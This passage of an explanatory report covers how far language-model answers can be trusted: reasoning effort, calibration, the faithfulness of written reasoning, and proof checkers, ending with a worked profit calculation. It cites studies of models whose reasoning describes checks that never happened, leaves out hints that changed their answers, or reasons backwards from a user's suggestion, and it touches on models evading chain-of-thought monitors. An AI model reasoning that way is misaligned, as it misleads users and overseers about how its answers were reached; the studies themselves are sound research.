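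Making the reasoning longer helped much less than switching it on. Going from low to high effort gave most models no consistent gain in accuracy, and gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 points. About 95 percent of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini's share of wrong answers fell by 4.4 points, but in 93 percent of the cases where it avoided an error, it did so by declining to answer.

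The effect of written reasoning also depends on where the answer comes from. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares Claude models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7 to 1.7 percent when the answer was in the context, but raised it from 20.1 to 25.2 percent when the model had to work out what would happen next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. One suggested explanation is that a longer simulation gives the model more chances to invent a plausible intermediate state.

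Misleading information in the prompt can cancel the benefit of written reasoning. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), reasoning raised the accuracy of two hybrid models, by 9.9 points for a Qwen model and 13.0 for Hunyuan, when the prompt contained no extra information. With misleading information, Qwen gained only 2 to 3 points from reasoning, and with two misleading passages, reasoning made Hunyuan less accurate. When reasoning was on, those two passages lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 19 points and Hunyuan's by about 21.

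### Does confidence match accuracy?

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80 percent confidence are correct. A calibrated model can still be wrong often, but a user can tell which answers need checking. Kalai and colleagues point out that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after its initial training but less so after reinforcement learning.

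*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compares the confidence that reasoning models and ordinary models express in words. The reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of 36 settings. They were also better calibrated on knowledge questions, where they were about as accurate as the ordinary models, so reasoning seems to improve calibration even when it doesn't produce more right answers. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to explore alternatives and check their work, which suggests that these habits cause at least part of the improvement.

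*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) also found better calibration on reasoning tasks, but its results on factual questions were mixed. On those questions, small models that had learned to reason by imitating written examples were often worse calibrated than ordinary models.

Longer reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. In the question about Mylopoulos, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that he might have become a fellow in 2005, then kept returning to that year. It described a list on the society's website and an entry on his CV, neither of which it could look up, and its wording became more certain. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 45.7 percent of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2 percent at high effort, so most of a long text can be support for an early guess.

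*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports a similar rise in confidence when Qwen3 models had to find false statements in a text. With reasoning on, the models found more of the false statements and answered less often that they were uncertain.

These results are compatible because calibration is an average over many answers, so a model can become better calibrated overall while a few wrong answers become more convincing. The studies also differ in whether they add reasoning or extend it. Adding some reasoning lets a model check what it has stored, but extending the reasoning may only produce more text about a fact the model lacks.

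A developer can also estimate confidence from the probabilities of the tokens instead of asking the model. Xu and colleagues tested how well this separates right answers from wrong ones. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaging over all the reasoning tokens gave Qwen3-32B a score of 0.72. Using only the 100 least certain tokens, out of more than 7,000 on average, raised it to 0.78. Most tokens are easy to predict, so averaging over all of them obscures the few places where the reasoning could have gone wrong. On a set of story-based logic puzzles, however, the score was only 0.50 even with this method. The score also measures only ranking, so a model could do well on it while overstating its confidence in every answer.

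### Does the text show how the model reached its answer?

Written reasoning can describe checks that never took place. When Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the bond set for Jeffrey Epstein in July 2006, the summary of its reasoning described finding the same figure in CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents. The model had no search tool. It answered $2 million, but the correct figure was $3,000.

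Written reasoning can also omit what determined the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In the other cases, a user would have read an argument for the answer with no mention of the hint that had changed it.

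Lindsey and colleagues traced a case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the written reasoning didn't reflect how the model reached its answer. They asked the model for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't easily compute that cosine. It worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 as the cosine because 5 × 0.8 = 4, and then presented 0.8 as a step toward the answer. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3.

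If a model settles on its answer before writing its reasoning, the reasoning may only justify that answer. Xu and colleagues probed for such an early answer and found none on parity and only a rough gist on common-sense questions. They also tried to predict upcoming tokens of the reasoning from the model's hidden states. The correct token was among the top five guesses more than half the time only for the next two tokens, so the model seems to plan only a little way ahead.

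Korbak and colleagues, among others, reply that hard problems force a model to write out the necessary steps. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything, because doing so takes almost no computation. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues repeated earlier tests but made the hidden behaviour harder, so that the model needed several steps to carry it out. The models then exposed those steps in their reasoning, which supports the reply.

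The reply covers only steps that the model can't do within a pass, and that limit changes. GPT-6 Astra solved 77 percent of a set of competition problems without written reasoning, so it may need little of the text it writes on problems of that difficulty. The reply also doesn't cover simple influences on a judgment, such as a user's stated opinion. A model's written reasoning about which job applicant to hire may therefore be a poor record of what affected its choice, even if its working on a long calculation is a good one.

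For some answers, the user doesn't need an accurate record of how the model reached them. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how the model found it, and a reader or a program can check each line.

### Checks outside the model

An outside check can justify much more trust than the model's own reasoning because it doesn't depend on how the model produced the answer. A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq is a program with a small core that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a model's invented steps then do no harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

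A checker also keeps errors from compounding. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines of Lean code, in 11 days. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, and nothing caught the errors, the chance of a correct proof would be about 1 in 440,000. With a checker, errors take time to fix but don't get into the finished proof. Voting and self-checking are weaker because they can repeat the model's own mistakes.

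Developers can apply the same method to software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the project, which started from existing fuzz tests. These are small programs that feed a library many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every possible input, but a fuzz test can try only a tiny share of them, since there are more than 2^500,000,000 different files under 64 megabytes.

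EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for any input under 64 megabytes, each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Rocq checked the proofs against the compiled programs. The guarantee assumes each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip and Linux.

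The proof doesn't establish that the libraries are free of other bugs. An image library could return the wrong picture without crashing, and code that none of the tests reaches could still crash. Claude also patched some bugs during the work, so in those cases the proof applies to the patched code, not the version people had been using. Anthropic also published specifications for targets it couldn't prove, which is useful because users can see that the proof is missing instead of receiving a false one.

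Someone still has to decide what to prove. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google, reports proofs about the code behind the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the security properties and how the chip behaves. Lean checks the proofs, but people have to trust those 26,000 lines, which are about 0.4 percent of the length of the proofs. If they describe the wrong property, a proof can be correct without establishing the intended one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty will be writing the right specification. They work for Runtime Verification, a company in this business, but their point follows directly from how proof checkers work.

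Most answers don't come with a formal proof, but simpler checks can still help. Passing a test suite shows that a program works on the tested inputs, which is much weaker than a proof covering every input. A calculator gives the right result for the expression it receives, but the model may send it the wrong expression. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that would never output a falsehood but would answer very few of the questions people ask. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise responds "I don't know".

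### One calculation, answered three ways

Suppose a shop earns $84 on each of 37 chairs, pays for 59 hours of work at $26 an hour, and sells 48 lamps for $71 each after buying them for $93 each. Its profit in dollars is

37 × 84 − 59 × 26 + 48 × (71 − 93) = 518

This expression has six operations on numbers below 100, like the arithmetic problems in Greenblatt's tests. Claude Opus 4.5 got 46.8 percent of those right without written steps. If that model immediately answers "518", a user who knows nothing else can give it a slightly less than even chance of being right. Newer models may do better, but the user would need their success rate on similar problems to know by how much. If asked again, the model might repeat the same mistake. Checking the last digit and the rough size of the answer isn't much safer, because models that failed at multiplication often got those parts right.

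**Answered with written steps.** The model might write:

- 37 × 84 = 3,108
- 59 × 26 = 1,534
- 71 − 93 = −22
- 48 × (−22) = −1,056
- 3,108 − 1,534 = 1,574
- 1,574 − 1,056 = 518

If each line is right 99.9 percent of the time and errors are independent, all six are right 99.4 percent of the time. A user who doesn't check the lines has to rely on a success rate like this, which the neat layout doesn't improve. Checking all six lines shows that the sum is correct, even if the model reached 518 in some other way.

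**Answered with a checked result.** If a calculator evaluates the expression and returns 518, the user can trust the arithmetic as much as they trust the calculator, regardless of the model's depth or the quality of its reasoning. But the expression may still not describe the shop correctly. If $84 is the price of a chair and not the profit on it, the real profit is lower, and the calculator can't detect the mistake.

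Even a proof checker can confirm the wrong number if the question is badly stated. Lean treats plain whole numbers as natural numbers by default, and these can't be negative, so it evaluates 71 − 93 as 0. If a shopkeeper's profit calculation included that subtraction, Lean would accept a proof that the result is 1,574. The proof would be valid for natural numbers, but it would overstate the actual profit by $1,056.
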